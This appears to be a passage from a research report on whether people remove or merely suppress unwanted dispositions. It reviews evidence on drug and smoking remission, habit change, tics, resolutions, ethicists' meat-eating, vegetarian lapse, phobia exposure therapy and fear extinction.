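A small yearly chance of quitting adds up over time. According to the American Cancer Society, 65% of Americans who had ever smoked were former smokers in 2024, and among those aged 65 or over it was 82%. The figure for the older group somewhat overstates how many smokers quit, because it leaves out smokers who died early.

For several drugs, the best timings come from an American survey of about 43,000 adults in 2001–2002. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues analysed it in *Probability and predictors of remission from life-time nicotine, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine* (2010), and Heyman (2013), in *Quitting Drugs*, fitted a simple curve to their data:

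share in remission after t years = A × (1 − e^(−rt))

Here A is the share who will eventually recover, and r is the rate at which those still dependent recover. For cocaine, A is 0.98 and r is 0.17, which gives 80% in remission after ten years.

| Drug | Years until half were in remission | In remission after ten years (from the curve) |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 4 | 80% |
| Marijuana | 6 | 68% |
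| Alcohol | 16 | 37% |
| Cigarettes | about 30 | 21% |

People take longest to give up the legal drugs, which is hard to explain if the strength of a drug's effect on the brain matters most. Circumstances seem to matter a good deal. Among people dependent on cocaine, Black Americans recovered at less than half the yearly rate of White Americans, and they probably didn't object to their addiction any less.

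If 8.8% of smokers quit for good each year, half would have quit in under eight years, but in the remission data this took about thirty. Some difference is expected, because the surveys are twenty years apart and one covers only dependent smokers while the other covers all smokers. But much of the gap is probably due to later relapse, which the six-month success rates do not count. Even among people who have gone a full year without smoking, more than a third may start again.

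Remission rates depend on how a survey defines remission. In the 2001–2002 survey, people counted as dependent if they had at least three of seven symptoms, such as withdrawal or failing to stop after vowing to. They counted as remitted once they had gone a year with two or fewer. In three national surveys that used this rule, 76% to 83% of people once dependent on a drug were in remission. Heyman compares these with an earlier survey that counted people as remitted only if they had no symptoms, in which the share was 57%. The earlier survey also included milder drug problems, so the stricter rule may not account for the whole difference.

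People can also recover from dependence on one drug but still depend on another or be mentally unwell. *Is Recovery from Cannabis Dependence Possible?* reports that 72% of Canadians who had ever been dependent on cannabis were in remission. Only 53% had been free of every addiction, mental illness and suicidal thought in the past year, compared with 92% of people who had never been dependent on cannabis.

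Many people with alcohol problems recover without giving up alcohol. *Recovery From DSM–IV Alcohol Dependence* (Dawson, Grant and colleagues, 2006) cites a 1992 American survey of people who had once been dependent. About 28% still had an alcohol disorder, 22% no longer drank, and 50% drank without meeting the criteria for a disorder. The paper also cites Canadian surveys in which more than three quarters of those who recovered did so without treatment. That fits the American data on drugs, in which only 16% of currently dependent people were receiving any treatment, including self-help groups.

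Day, Manitsa and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,061 people by telephone for *The UK National Recovery Survey*, and 5% said they had once had a drug or alcohol problem but no longer did.

### Heroin users who came home from Vietnam

The most famous recoveries were among American soldiers who had used heroin in Vietnam and were not expected to recover. In 1971 American politicians feared that returning soldiers would bring a heroin epidemic home. The military began testing soldiers' urine before they left Vietnam, and anyone who tested positive for opiates had to stay about two more weeks to detoxify. The government also asked Lee Robins to find out what happened to the men afterwards.

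Hall and Weier (2016) review Robins' results in *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*. Robins took a random sample of 450 men who came home in September 1971 and another 450 who had tested positive that month. Her team interviewed 95% of them eight to twelve months later and took urine samples from nearly all to check their answers.

In the random sample, 34% of the men had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% had used it heavily enough to suffer withdrawal. After coming home, 10% of all the men used heroin at least once and just under 1% became addicted again. That 1% is about one in twenty of those who had shown signs of addiction in Vietnam, which agrees with the 5% mentioned earlier. Over three years, about 5% of all the men were addicted at some point. Even if all of them had also been addicted in Vietnam, at least three quarters of the men addicted there stayed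 free of addiction for those three years.

Most of the men said heroin was easy to get where they lived, which makes their abstinence stronger evidence of removal than if they had simply lost access to the drug. Of those who used it again, only about one in ten became addicted. But heroin in Vietnam was about 90% pure and cost around $6 a day, so men could smoke it. At home it was less than 10% pure and cost $20 a bag, and the practical way to use it was to inject it, which most of the men had never done. They told Robins that they stayed away because they feared addiction, illness and arrest, and because friends and family strongly disapproved. Nobody knows how many would have started again if they had gone back to Vietnam.

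The veterans drank less in Vietnam, where the army allowed them only beer, and more again once they were home. After three years, alcohol abuse was a major problem for more than a third of them, especially those who had used heroin. Some of the heroin users had been heavy drinkers before the war, so they may have switched from alcohol to heroin and then back. For these men, the wish to be intoxicated seems to have lasted longer than the addiction to heroin.

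### Why clinics see so few recoveries

Many doctors found Robins's results hard to believe, because more than 90% of the heroin addicts treated in the United States at the time relapsed within a year. Both sets of figures can be right. The patients in treatment at any one time tend to be those who have had the disorder longest, and judging the disorder by them is a mistake called the "clinician's illusion".

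Suppose that 100 people a year become addicted to some drug. Ninety recover after two years and ten stay addicted for thirty. After thirty years of this, there are 90 × 2 = 180 short-term addicts and 10 × 30 = 300 long-term addicts. The long-term addicts are 10% of everyone who becomes addicted but 63% of everyone who is addicted at that point. If they are also five times as likely as the short-term addicts to go to a clinic, they make up 89% of its patients. A doctor there would see hardly anyone recover, even though 90% of people who become addicted recover after two years.

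This problem was extreme in the early research. Heyman notes that until the mid-1970s almost all studies of addicts followed people who had been in treatment, usually in American prison hospitals. In some of these studies, nearly all the patients were men with long arrest records and poor work histories. Robins's data illustrate the problem, because the few veterans who became addicted again and sought treatment relapsed about as often as civilian patients did.

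Heyman's own findings suggest that the illusion comes less from doctors seeing too many long-term addicts than from which addicts seek treatment. If the yearly chance of recovery really is the same however long someone has been addicted, seeing too many long-term addicts would not make a doctor too gloomy. The poor clinic results must then come mainly from who seeks treatment, in particular the many patients with other psychiatric and medical problems.

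Surveys also tend to miss people who are dead, homeless or avoiding officials, and these people are unlikely to have quit successfully. Heyman concludes that too few addicts are missing to change the overall result. He may be right for cocaine and marijuana in 2001, but that assumption is riskier for a drug that kills a large share of its users.

### Brain disease or disordered choice

Researchers draw different conclusions about addiction from these recoveries. One side regards it as a chronic brain disease. In 1996 the addiction specialists Charles O'Brien and Thomas McLellan placed it among disorders that need long-term or lifelong treatment, and others have compared it to asthma, which an inhaler controls but does not cure. In this report's terms, this side expects suppression at best. Heyman, a leading critic of this view, thinks addiction is a disorder of choice, in which people repeatedly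 make decisions that are bad for them but remain able to decide otherwise.

People who consider addiction a disease mainly cite evidence that drugs change the brain. Brain scans of addicts differ from those of other people, and rats that give themselves cocaine develop altered nerve cells. Heyman replies that all behaviour has a basis in the brain, so what matters is whether these changes stop people from quitting. He wrote in 2013 that nobody had shown they do. Even after taking large amounts of cocaine, most rats switched to saccharin when they had the choice. Among people, the yearly chance of recovery did not fall with more years of dependence, although one would expect it to if drugs kept weakening the ability to stop.

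That last argument is weaker than it seems. The survey began counting when people first became dependent. If drugs do most of their damage before then, the chance of recovery would be low from the start and could stay level afterwards. A steady rate in the population is also weak evidence about any one person's chances, since some people may find it harder to quit over time while others settle down, find work or have children.

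A second argument for the disease view is that addiction is partly inherited, as studies of twins and adopted children clearly show for alcoholism. Heyman points out that religious and political beliefs are partly inherited too, and few people would call those compulsive. This limited point seems right, since heredity can make a disposition stronger or more common without determining whether a person can resist it.

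Heyman thinks the high rate of recovery is itself strong evidence against addiction being a chronic disease. In the first of the national surveys he used, recovery from drug problems passed 80% among the oldest people, while recovery from other psychiatric disorders never passed 50% in any age group. If most people who meet the criteria for addiction recover without treatment, the claim that addicts in general need lifelong care is false. Defenders of the disease view can answer that many diseases get better, and that "chronic" was only ever meant to describe the severe cases that doctors treat, but neither point shows that addicts in general need lifelong care.

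Heyman argues that people can choose to keep doing something they reject because a choice can look best today and still be part of the worst way to live. Imagine someone for whom a day without alcohol is worth 10 points. Drinking adds 3 points that day but takes 1 point from each of the next ten days. Someone who never drinks gets 10 points a day, and someone who drinks every day gets 10 + 3 − 10, or 3. If the daily drinker stops, the first sober day is worth nothing, because the previous ten days of drinking still take away 10 points. Drinking always adds 3 points to the current day, so it always looks better to someone who compares only today's options.

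This idea fits Flanagan's mornings fairly well. At 6:15 he was judging his life as a whole, but by seven he was choosing between beer and no beer. On this account, he could drink without being overpowered by any force or changing his mind about drinking. Some experimental evidence also supports the idea. Heyman and the psychologist Richard Herrnstein set up a task in which the best choice at each moment led to the lowest total reward, and their subjects drifted towards that total.

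The disease and choice views of addiction are closer in practice than the dispute makes them seem. Heyman allows that compulsion and choice can be points on a continuum, though he denies that addiction is a borderline case. Both sides can accept that addicts respond to prizes for clean urine samples and that some people fail to quit for decades. They differ mainly on what to expect of someone who has stopped. Those who see addiction as a disease consider that person still ill and in need of monitoring, while those who see it as a choice think the person is at risk mainly if their circumstances, or the way they weigh them, change back.

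### Whether the craving goes

Few of these studies can show whether people who have stopped for many years have lost the craving or are managing it. The diagnostic criteria in the big surveys did not include craving, and most smoking surveys only include questions about cigarettes. Clinicians tend to assume that the danger of relapse remains. Heyman quotes a textbook that describes recovery as never-ending and adds that "the term cure is avoided".

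The rate of late relapse puts an upper limit on how many people have lost the disposition. If more than a third of smokers who have gone a year without a cigarette later return to smoking, then fewer than two thirds can have lost the disposition at one year, and the true share could be far lower. Relapse probably becomes rarer with time. Heyman judges that recovery from drug dependence is fairly stable after the age of 30, although successful suppression would also produce stable behaviour.

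People who use the drug again without losing control provide a better test of whether the disposition is gone than people who abstain. Half of the formerly dependent drinkers in the 1992 survey were drinking without an alcohol disorder, and most veterans who tried heroin after returning home did not become addicted again. More had changed in these people than their willingness to abstain. The disposition may not have disappeared entirely, though, since a drinker can have no diagnosis and still work hard to stop at two glasses.

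One of Heyman's laboratory findings suggests that part of the disposition can outlast drug use. In a task like the one he ran with Herrnstein, both current and former heavy drug users were more likely than other people to choose what was best at the moment and do worse overall. They may have had this tendency before they took drugs, in which case quitting did not change it.

For now, the figures on smoking and drugs mostly measure behaviour. They show that most people who become dependent eventually stop, usually after failing at least once, but they don't show how many still want what they gave up. That question could become easier to answer with trials of treatments that target the urge itself, such as psilocybin and semaglutide, or that teach people to tolerate it, such as mindfulness-based relapse prevention, because researchers testing these treatments have more reason to measure craving.

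## Everyday habits, moral resolutions and tics

People do much of their daily activity without deciding to. *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits* (Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt, 2005) cites a diary study in which people did 47% of their daily activities almost every day and usually in the same place. Deciding to stop an unwanted habit often has surprisingly little effect, even when no drug is involved.

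### How a cue comes to set off an action

A habit usually begins as an ordinary choice. Someone enters a dark room, wants light and reaches for the switch. Repetition links the action in memory to whatever is usually present, such as a place, a time of day or another person. Eventually, entering a dark room is enough to make the person reach for the switch, which is why people flick it even during a power cut. *Creatures of habit* gives the similar example of people saying "amen" at the end of a public prayer.

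Deciding to stop a habit does little to weaken its tie to the situation that triggers it, because the brain seems to pick up decisions quickly but learn habits slowly, from many repetitions. Wood and Neal (2007) argue that a habit barely shifts when a person's goals change, or when the person occasionally does something else. Suppose a man who always eats crisps in front of the television resolves on Monday to stop. By Thursday he has gone three evenings without crisps, but after hundreds of earlier evenings he still associates the sofa with them. This fits studies that try to predict behaviour, which find that people's intentions are a good guide to what they will do when the action isn't habitual, but that people tend to carry on with strong habits whatever they intend.

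A habit's cue prompts an unconscious urge, which leads to action only if no competing impulse wins, according to Medical Xpress's (2024) summary of an analysis by researchers at the University of Surrey. The man on the sofa can therefore leave the crisps in the cupboard every night and still have the habit, which means he is suppressing it rather than removing it. The analysis itself, *What is habit and how can it be used* (Gardner, 2024), suggests that forming a habit may be neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting change.

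Psychologists disagree about how mechanical habits are. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reanalysed data on action slips, in which people do the usual thing by mistake, and concluded that cues activate habitual responses regardless of goals. *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, a reply by the researchers who had collected the data, argues that a finer analysis supports the opposite view, that people acting out of habit are still pursuing a goal. If so, the man on the sofa wants something from the crisps, perhaps comfort, and finding it elsewhere might help him more than the cue-and-response account implies.

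### Moving away from the cue

If surroundings keep a habit going, a change of surroundings should break it whether or not the person is trying to change. Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt tested this on 115 students transferring to Texas A&M University. One month before and one month after the move, the students reported how often they exercised, read a newspaper and watched television, where and with whom they did each, and how much they intended to.

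The students' habits survived the move only when the relevant circumstances stayed the same. For example, students who had read the newspaper with other people kept reading it if they still had company. When the circumstances changed, the habit weakened, and in some cases students with strong habits began to act on their current intentions. The move also changed some of those intentions, but these changes could not explain why the habits weakened.

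The study relied on self-reports, followed students for only a month after the move, and lost 47 students who never completed the second survey. It also shows a drawback of moving to break unwanted habits, since new surroundings can disrupt an exercise habit someone is proud of as well as a television habit they dislike.

Wood and her co-authors also cite a study by Todd Heatherton and Patricia Nichols, who collected people's accounts of trying to change something in their lives. About 36% of the successful attempts involved moving to a new place, compared with 13% of the unsuccessful ones. Another 13% of the successful attempts involved changing the immediate surroundings, which none of the unsuccessful ones did. People who move often change jobs or partners at the same time, so the difference can't all be attributed to location. But the pattern is still consistent with the recoveries of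 heroin users who came home from Vietnam.

None of this shows that the link between cue and action has disappeared. The researchers didn't send the students back to their old rooms to see whether the habits returned. *Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change*, a later review, describes changing cues as a way to keep a habit from being activated, which suggests that the habit is still there. The review also recommends rewarding a new action and making the old one harder to perform. A person who moves house and never thinks about crisps again has avoided the cue, which counts as suppression here, though it may take no effort.

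### Training a competing response

People with tics cannot move away from the cue, because it is a sensation in their own body. A tic is a sudden repeated movement or sound, such as a hard blink or a grunt, and an uncomfortable urge often comes just before it. People with Tourette syndrome have both kinds. The usual behavioural treatment is habit reversal training, and *A Comprehensive Review of Tic Disorders in Children* describes how it works:

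1. The patient and therapist rank the tics by how distressing they are, and start with the worst.
2. The patient practises noticing the tic and its early signs, especially the urge.
3. When the urge comes, the patient deliberately does something incompatible with the tic, such as tensing the opposing muscles.
4. The patient repeats this until it becomes easier and more effective.

Therapists use the same steps for hair-pulling, where the competing response might be to clench a fist until the urge passes.

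*Recent Advances in Understanding and Managing Tourette Syndrome* summarises the best-known trial, published in 2010, of 126 children aged 9 to 17 with Tourette syndrome or another long-lasting tic disorder. One group had eight sessions of habit reversal over ten weeks, along with relaxation and other techniques, and the other had supportive therapy and education. An examiner who didn't know which treatment each child had received judged 52.5% of the first group to be much or very much improved, compared with 18.5% of the second.

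Most of the children who improved still had tics. On a standard severity scale, the habit reversal group's average score fell from 24.7 to 17.1, about 70% of its starting level, while the comparison group's fell from 24.6 to 21.1. The treatment therefore accounted for about four points of the drop, roughly a sixth of the starting score.

Of the responders whom the researchers saw again at six months, 87% were still doing better. If the responders they didn't see had done equally well, about 46% of all the treated children would have been much improved at six months. But responders had three monthly booster sessions, so some treatment continued for half of that period.

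Nathan Azrin and Gregory Nunn, who introduced habit reversal in 1973, called it "a method of eliminating nervous habits and tics". Later writers claim less for it, and the review of tic disorders groups it with treatments based on tic suppression. A related treatment, in which patients hold back their tics while facing whatever provokes them, is meant to make the urge to tic less unpleasant. That would be closer to removal, but a child's severity score can fall either because the urges are weaker or because the child has become better at holding back tics.

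Learning about tics does not seem to reduce them. Rizzo, Pellico and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Behavioral, Educational, and Pharmacological Treatments in Youths*, assigned 110 young people with tics to behaviour therapy, medication or education for ten weeks. Tics became less severe with behaviour therapy or medication, but not with education alone. In habit reversal, patients must notice the urge to tic, but they also need something to do when they notice it.

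### New Year's resolutions

Most people who want to change a habit have no therapist and just resolve to do better. *A large-scale experiment on New Year's resolutions* (Oscarsson, Carlbring and colleagues, 2020) reviews the few studies of how such resolutions turn out. In the longest study, John Norcross and a colleague followed 200 Americans who had made resolutions about weight, smoking, relationships and other matters.

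| Time since New Year | Still keeping the resolution |
|---|---|
| One week | 77% |
| One month | 55% |
| Three months | 43% |
| Six months | 40% |
| Two years | 19% |

Nearly a quarter had failed within a week. The success rate levelled off between three and six months but had halved again by two years.

In a later study, Norcross and colleagues compared 159 people who had made a resolution with 123 who had a similar problem and hoped to deal with it later. After six months, 46% of the first group reported success, compared with 4% of the second. The 4% figure is unusually direct evidence about people who see a fault and put off doing anything about it. The comparison doesn't show that making a resolution causes success, because people who are ready to change are more likely to make one. In an older study of weight loss, people who had resolved to lose weight did no better than a control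 group.

Oscarsson and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in Sweden, with 1,062 people who signed up in the last week of 2016. After a year, 55% of those who replied considered themselves successful. But only 69% replied, so if everyone who didn't reply had failed, the success rate would be 38%. The participants had volunteered for a study of resolutions, so they were probably keener than most people to keep theirs.

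People whose main resolution was to start or do more of something succeeded more often than people who wanted to stop or avoid something (58.9% against 47.1%). The lower figure is the relevant one here, since removing a rejected disposition normally means stopping something. Wood's account of habit may explain the difference. Someone who resolves to run before breakfast can attach a new action to the morning, while someone who resolves to stop snacking still meets all the old cues and has no new action to perform in response.

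This doesn't show that rewording a resolution improves people's chances, because participants chose their own goals, and taking up running may just be easier than giving up sugar. The researchers partly tested the effect of rewording by asking one group to frame their goals as something to approach, make them specific and set interim targets. That group did no better than people who had almost no support. A third group, which had some support but none of this advice on goals, did slightly better than both.

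Oscarsson and colleagues suspect that specific goals made failure harder to overlook. Someone who resolves to exercise twice a week knows when they haven't, while someone who resolves to take better care of themselves can nearly always find some evidence of success. Participants rated their own success from 0% to 100%, and nobody checked their ratings. Anyone at 70% or above counted as a success. The figures therefore measure how many people felt they were broadly keeping a resolution, and some of them may have changed very little.

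### Ethics professors and meat

People who make resolutions have already decided to try, so ethics professors are a better guide to how often a judgement leads to an attempt. They think about right and wrong for a living, whether or not they plan to change anything. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) reports a 2009 survey in which Eric Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust asked 573 professors in five American states about their moral views and their own behaviour. The widest disagreement was over eating the meat of mammals, such as beef or pork.

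| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated eating it regularly as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Average meals a week that included it | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Reported never eating it | 27% | 20% | 13% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but not much less likely to have eaten it the night before. They were about twice as likely to report eating no meat at all. Even if every ethicist who ate no meat also condemned eating it, fewer than half of those who condemned it (27 out of 60) had given it up. Some of the rest may have eaten it too rarely to count as eating it "regularly", but 27% of the ethicists who condemned eating meat had eaten it at their last evening meal.

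The true amounts were probably higher. Among professors who claimed to eat meat at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it the previous evening, compared with the 14% at most that their claims implied. Schwitzgebel and Rust could check honesty better on a question about email, because they had sent many of the same professors three messages that seemed to come from students. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email, only 31% had answered all three. These gaps between claims and behaviour are a reason to be wary of the resolution studies too.

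Appetite and habit can't be the whole explanation. Ethicists were also more likely than professors outside philosophy to think it bad not to be registered as an organ donor (60% versus 42%). Registering is quick and requires no self-control afterwards, yet nearly equal shares of the two groups had a donor symbol on their driving licence (68% and 69%). In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude from the whole series of studies that ethicists behave about as well as other professors.

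The one exception concerns meat. In *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2019), Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in German-speaking countries. Ethicists there again had stricter views on vegetarianism, but this time they also reported behaviour that matched those views.

Schwitzgebel and Rust consider several explanations for the general result. Moral reflection may have no effect on behaviour, or it may improve some people's conduct while helping others to excuse themselves. Ethicists might even have started out behaving worse than their colleagues and improved to average through reflection. In the voting data, ethicists voted no more often than other professors, but their opinions about the duty to vote matched their own voting records more closely. The simplest explanation is that they had adjusted their opinions to fit what they already did, which is a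 form of re-endorsement.

### How many vegetarians lapse

Some people do act on the judgement and give up meat, but most of them seem to start eating it again. Faunalytics (2014), a research organisation that serves animal advocates, surveyed 11,399 Americans and found that 84% of those who had ever been vegetarian or vegan no longer were. According to its summary of the study, 53% of those who lapsed did so within a year. That is about 45% of everyone who had taken up the diet.

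Other surveys give very different results. *Risks of ischaemic heart disease and stroke in meat eaters, fish eaters, and vegetarians* includes 9,269 British vegetarians who described their diet twice, on average 14 years apart, and 73% were still vegetarian the second time. This figure and the American one can both be right, because the American one includes everybody who ever tried the diet, while a survey of current vegetarians over-represents long-term ones, just as clinics over-represent long-term addicts.

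Lapsed vegetarians don't return to eating as much meat as they did before. On average they eat only slightly more than half as much as Americans in general, although some may have eaten less to begin with. Among people who have kept to the diet, 63% gave disgust at meat or other animal products as one of their reasons, and 52% gave taste. Some of them may have lost the desire for meat, which would count as removing the disposition. Others probably never liked meat much, so they found it easy to give up.

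### Whether the judgement was only weak

Many of these people may never have really rejected eating meat, and the professors' ratings give this some support. On a scale where 1 meant very bad and 5 meant neutral, the ethicists' average rating for eating meat was 4.0, which is mild disapproval. Only twelve of the professors rated it very bad, while 76% gave that rating to stealing $1,000 from a host. None of the twelve had eaten meat the previous evening.

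But it's unclear whether people disapproved of eating meat before or after they gave it up. Calling it very bad is easier after giving it up, and people who still eat meat have a motive to rate it leniently. *Meat Philosophy*, a blog post, quotes a further analysis by Schwitzgebel in which 78% of the professors who never ate mammal meat thought eating it was bad, compared with 32% of those who sometimes did. Among the meat-eaters, moral opinion had little or no connection with how much they ate. If stronger disapproval steadily reduced consumption, the meat-eaters who disapproved should have eaten noticeably less than the others.

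A fairer test measures conviction before the outcome is known. Faunalytics' *Going Vegan Or Vegetarian* did this with 222 people who had started changing their diet in the previous two months. More than 90% expected to continue permanently, and only 9% gave up during the next six months. Those who were surest at the start were the most likely to persist. Faunalytics estimates that 43% of all new vegetarians and vegans give up within six months, including those who quit too early to join the study, but warns that the estimate depends on several assumptions. The difference between 9% and 43% suggests that weak commitment explains many early failures.

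Weak conviction explains lapses after years of vegetarianism less well than it explains early ones. *Staying Vegetarian and Vegan* (Stahler, Mangels and Wasserman, 2025) reports a national poll in which 5% of American adults had been vegetarian for at least three years and then stopped, while 4% were currently vegetarian or vegan. So roughly half or more of the people who had kept to the diet for three years had since stopped, and people who hardly believed in it would probably have stopped sooner. When Faunalytics asked lapsed vegetarians for their main reason, 32% mentioned dissatisfaction with the food, 26% health, 13% social difficulties and only 6% a lack of motivation. More than a third were interested in trying again.

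## Phobias, obsessions and other problems treated by therapy

Some of the ethicists who ate meat may never have firmly rejected doing so. People with phobias are usually surer that they reject their fear, since it is unpleasant, gets in their way and protects them from very little. *Specific phobia* (2012) describes a woman called Tamara who stopped her car in the middle of a motorway and fled because she had seen a spider on the rear-view mirror. On reflection, she almost certainly didn't think the spider was more dangerous than the traffic.

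Maijer, Merckelbach and Muris (2000), in *Self-reported automaticity and irrationality in spider phobia*, asked 39 women with spider phobia and 41 people without it how irrational and how automatic their reactions to spiders were. The women with the phobia were as ready as the others to call their attitude irrational but, unlike the others, felt that their reactions were automatic and outside their control. Recognising that their fear was unreasonable had not been enough to remove it.

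People with phobias may not fully recognise that their fear is irrational, though. In other experiments, they strongly believed that the thing they feared would hurt them or make them behave foolishly, and that they would be unable to cope. Someone can sincerely call a fear irrational on a questionnaire and still expect to be harmed when there is a spider in the room, which is close to Schwitzgebel's idea of being between believing and not believing. According to *Canadian clinical practice guidelines for the management of anxiety, posttraumatic stress*, the previous American diagnostic manual required patients to recognise that their fear was excessive, but the current one requires only that the fear is out of proportion to the danger.

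### Three hours with a spider

The standard treatment is exposure therapy, in which people face what they fear, in steps, until the fear subsides. The psychologist Lars-Göran Öst used to do this in weekly sessions over two months or more. He then asked a patient with spider phobia whether she would like to try it all in one go, and it took two and a half hours. *Support on four paws*, the plan for a trial of therapy dogs, sets out how therapists use his method today. They bring three spiders, from about 1 cm to 5 cm across including the legs, and start with the smallest. The patient:

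1. catches the spider with a glass and a postcard;
2. touches it with a finger;
3. lets it walk on their hand;
4. lets it walk on their body.

The therapist explains and demonstrates each step, and the patient then repeats it until their self-rated anxiety has fallen by half. *One-session treatment of specific phobias* (2008) explains that the steps also test what the patient expects. For example, a patient who is sure that the spider will run straight for her face can watch where it goes.

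In a trial of treatments for spider phobia published in 1991, the procedure made a large difference. The trial randomly assigned 34 people to either one session of up to three hours with a therapist or two weeks of working through exposure alone with a specially written manual. Of the therapist's patients, 71% met a strict standard of improvement, compared with 6% of those with the manual (about twelve people and one person respectively, if the groups were equal in size). Both percentages were the same a year later. The people with the manual wanted to change and knew what to do, but they may have avoided the hardest steps, as people with phobias tend to do. The groups did not differ on physiological measures, so the trial is better evidence of a change in behaviour and reported fear than of a change in the body's reaction.

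Later results were mostly good too. In *One-session group treatment of spider phobia*, Öst (1996) treated 42 people in groups, and they kept or extended their gains over the following year. In *Large Group Exposure Treatment*, Wannemueller, Appelbaum and colleagues (2016) had 78 people with a strong fear of spiders learn mainly from watching someone else's exposure. Most measures of fear fell by 0.69 to 1.21 standard deviations. In *One session treatment (OST) is equivalent to multi‐session cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT)*, Wright, Tindall and colleagues (2022) found that a single session worked as well as a longer course of therapy for children with various phobias.

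The share of patients who count as successes varies widely. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, cites a review in which up to 90% of patients showed clinically significant improvement. *Half of group free of phobia after a single treatment* (Åblad, 2009) reports success in 55% of children. The largest analysis, by Pim Cuijpers and colleagues in World Psychiatry (2024), found a response rate of 32% for specific phobias, compared with 9% in control groups.

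Much of this variation probably comes from how success is defined. Cuijpers and colleagues counted people as responding only if their symptom score had at least halved, and counted everyone who dropped out as a failure. By this standard, a woman whose score has fallen by 45% has not responded, even if she can now carry a spider out of the house. The researchers also had to estimate the rates from average scores, because most trials don't report how many people improved by half. The 90% figure is the upper limit given in a review and a poor guide to what a typical patient can expect.

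Most of the follow-ups last no more than about a year. *Treating Multiple Chemical Sensitivity as a Specific Phobia Using Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* cites a meta-analysis that found too few good studies beyond six months to establish how long the improvement lasts.

*Treatment adequacy of anxiety disorders among young adults in Finland* notes that people whose only problem is a specific phobia very rarely seek professional help. Most people can avoid spiders fairly easily, which may be why so few attempt a treatment that takes an afternoon. People who recognize their phobias therefore seem to keep them mainly because they don't try to remove them. By contrast, more than half of smokers try to quit each year, and most of those who try fail.

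### Obsessions and compulsions

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted thoughts that keep coming back, such as that their hands are contaminated, and feel driven to perform rituals, such as washing, to relieve the distress. The ritual helps for a few minutes, but it also keeps the person from finding out what would have happened without it. In a therapy called exposure with response prevention, a patient might touch a door handle and then not wash. The distress rises and eventually falls by itself, and the patient moves on to something harder, such as touching a toilet seat and then eating lunch.

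A clinic in Bergen, Norway, gives this treatment for OCD over four consecutive days. In *The Bergen 4-Day OCD Treatment Delivered in a Group Setting*, Hansen, Hagen and colleagues (2018) report that nearly 70% of patients in earlier work with the method were in remission at six months. None of the 65 patients who started treatment in their own study dropped out, even though 60% had severe or extreme OCD.

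Patients in other programmes have been less likely to stay well. In *Three-Week Inpatient Treatment of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, 79.7% of patients had responded by discharge, but 28.9% relapsed within six months. If everyone who relapsed had responded at first, about half of the patients were still better at that point. Patients with the worst symptoms before treatment were the most likely to relapse. *Early maladaptive schemas impact on long-term outcome in patients treated with group* followed up 40 of 65 patients about eight years after a twelve-week course, and 61.5% said they had received more treatment for OCD since then.

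People who need more treatment can still succeed. *CBT and pharmacotherapy after nonresponse for anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders in youth*, a 2026 review, covers young people whose first treatment had not worked. After a second treatment, 39% of those with OCD were in remission, rising to 53% at later follow-ups. The rise may not be real, because fewer studies had a follow-up, but the 39% alone shows that one failed attempt is a poor predictor of whether the next will work.

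### Why fear can come back

Exposure therapy grew out of laboratory work on extinction, in which an animal or person learns to fear a signal and then meets it repeatedly without harm until the fear fades. Suppose a rat hears a tone just before each of several electric shocks. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic theory of learning, the rat's fear of the tone is a single number that moves towards whatever actually happens:

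new strength = old strength + r × (outcome − old strength)

The outcome is 1 if a shock follows and 0 if it doesn't, and r is the speed of learning. If r is 0.3 and the fear starts at 1, one tone without a shock lowers it to 0.7, and ten lower it to about 0.03. The model keeps no other record of the shocks, so extinction should erase the fear.

Researchers now widely accept that this prediction is wrong, as *The computational nature of memory modification* explains, because extinguished fear returns in at least three situations:

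- After a delay. The fear grows back with time alone, which researchers call spontaneous recovery.
- In another place. The fear returns when the rat hears the tone outside the cage where extinction took place, which is called renewal.
- After a fresh shock. A shock without the tone makes the rat fear the tone again, which is called reinstatement.

None of these should happen if the fear had dropped to 0.03. The psychologist Mark Bouton proposed that extinction leaves the old memory in place and adds a new one, that the tone is now safe. The two memories compete whenever the rat hears the tone, and the surroundings help determine which one prevails. According to *From neuroscience to evidence based psychological treatments*, the fear memory is stable and carries over easily to new places, while the safety memory is fragile and tied to the place where it formed. *From Extinction Learning to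 Anxiety Treatment* describes how fear tends to prevail even in a room the animal has never seen.

Someone who has spent three hours with spiders in a clinic may therefore still be frightened by one in the bath at home. Michelle Craske, a psychologist who has done much to apply Bouton's idea to therapy, recommends practising in many places. She also recommends designing each exposure to contradict a specific expectation, rather than waiting for anxiety to drop.

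Bouton's account isn't the only possible one. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* adds to the Rescorla-Wagner model an inhibition that attaches to the place where extinction happened and decays with time. The revised model predicts that fear will recover less over time if it is tested somewhere else, which nobody seems to have checked. Renewal also doesn't always occur. In *Enhanced Discriminative Fear Learning of Phobia-Irrelevant Stimuli in Spider-Fearful Individuals*, people learned a new fear in one virtual reality setting, lost it in another, and did not show it again when they returned to the first. But the delay between the stages was short, which may have let the safety learning spread to both settings.

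Both Bouton's account and the revised model leave the old association intact, and the evidence for this is strong whenever fear does return. It is weaker as a claim about every successful patient. A fear that comes back must have survived in some form, but a fear that stays away may be dormant or gone, and no test of behaviour can rule out that some future shock would revive it. (Much the same problem arises with abilities that developers have trained out of language models, which can return after a little retraining.)

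After treatment for a phobia, people often still dislike what they feared. Many people treated for a fear of spiders, for example, still describe them as nasty little animals, even though they avoid them much less. This dislike may matter, because in two laboratory studies, people who still rated a signal as unpleasant after extinction (repeated exposure to the signal without a shock) reported more fear of it after a new shock.

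Successful exposure therefore falls somewhere between suppression and removal. The patient stays calm without effort, but the fear may still return.

### Trying to erase the memory

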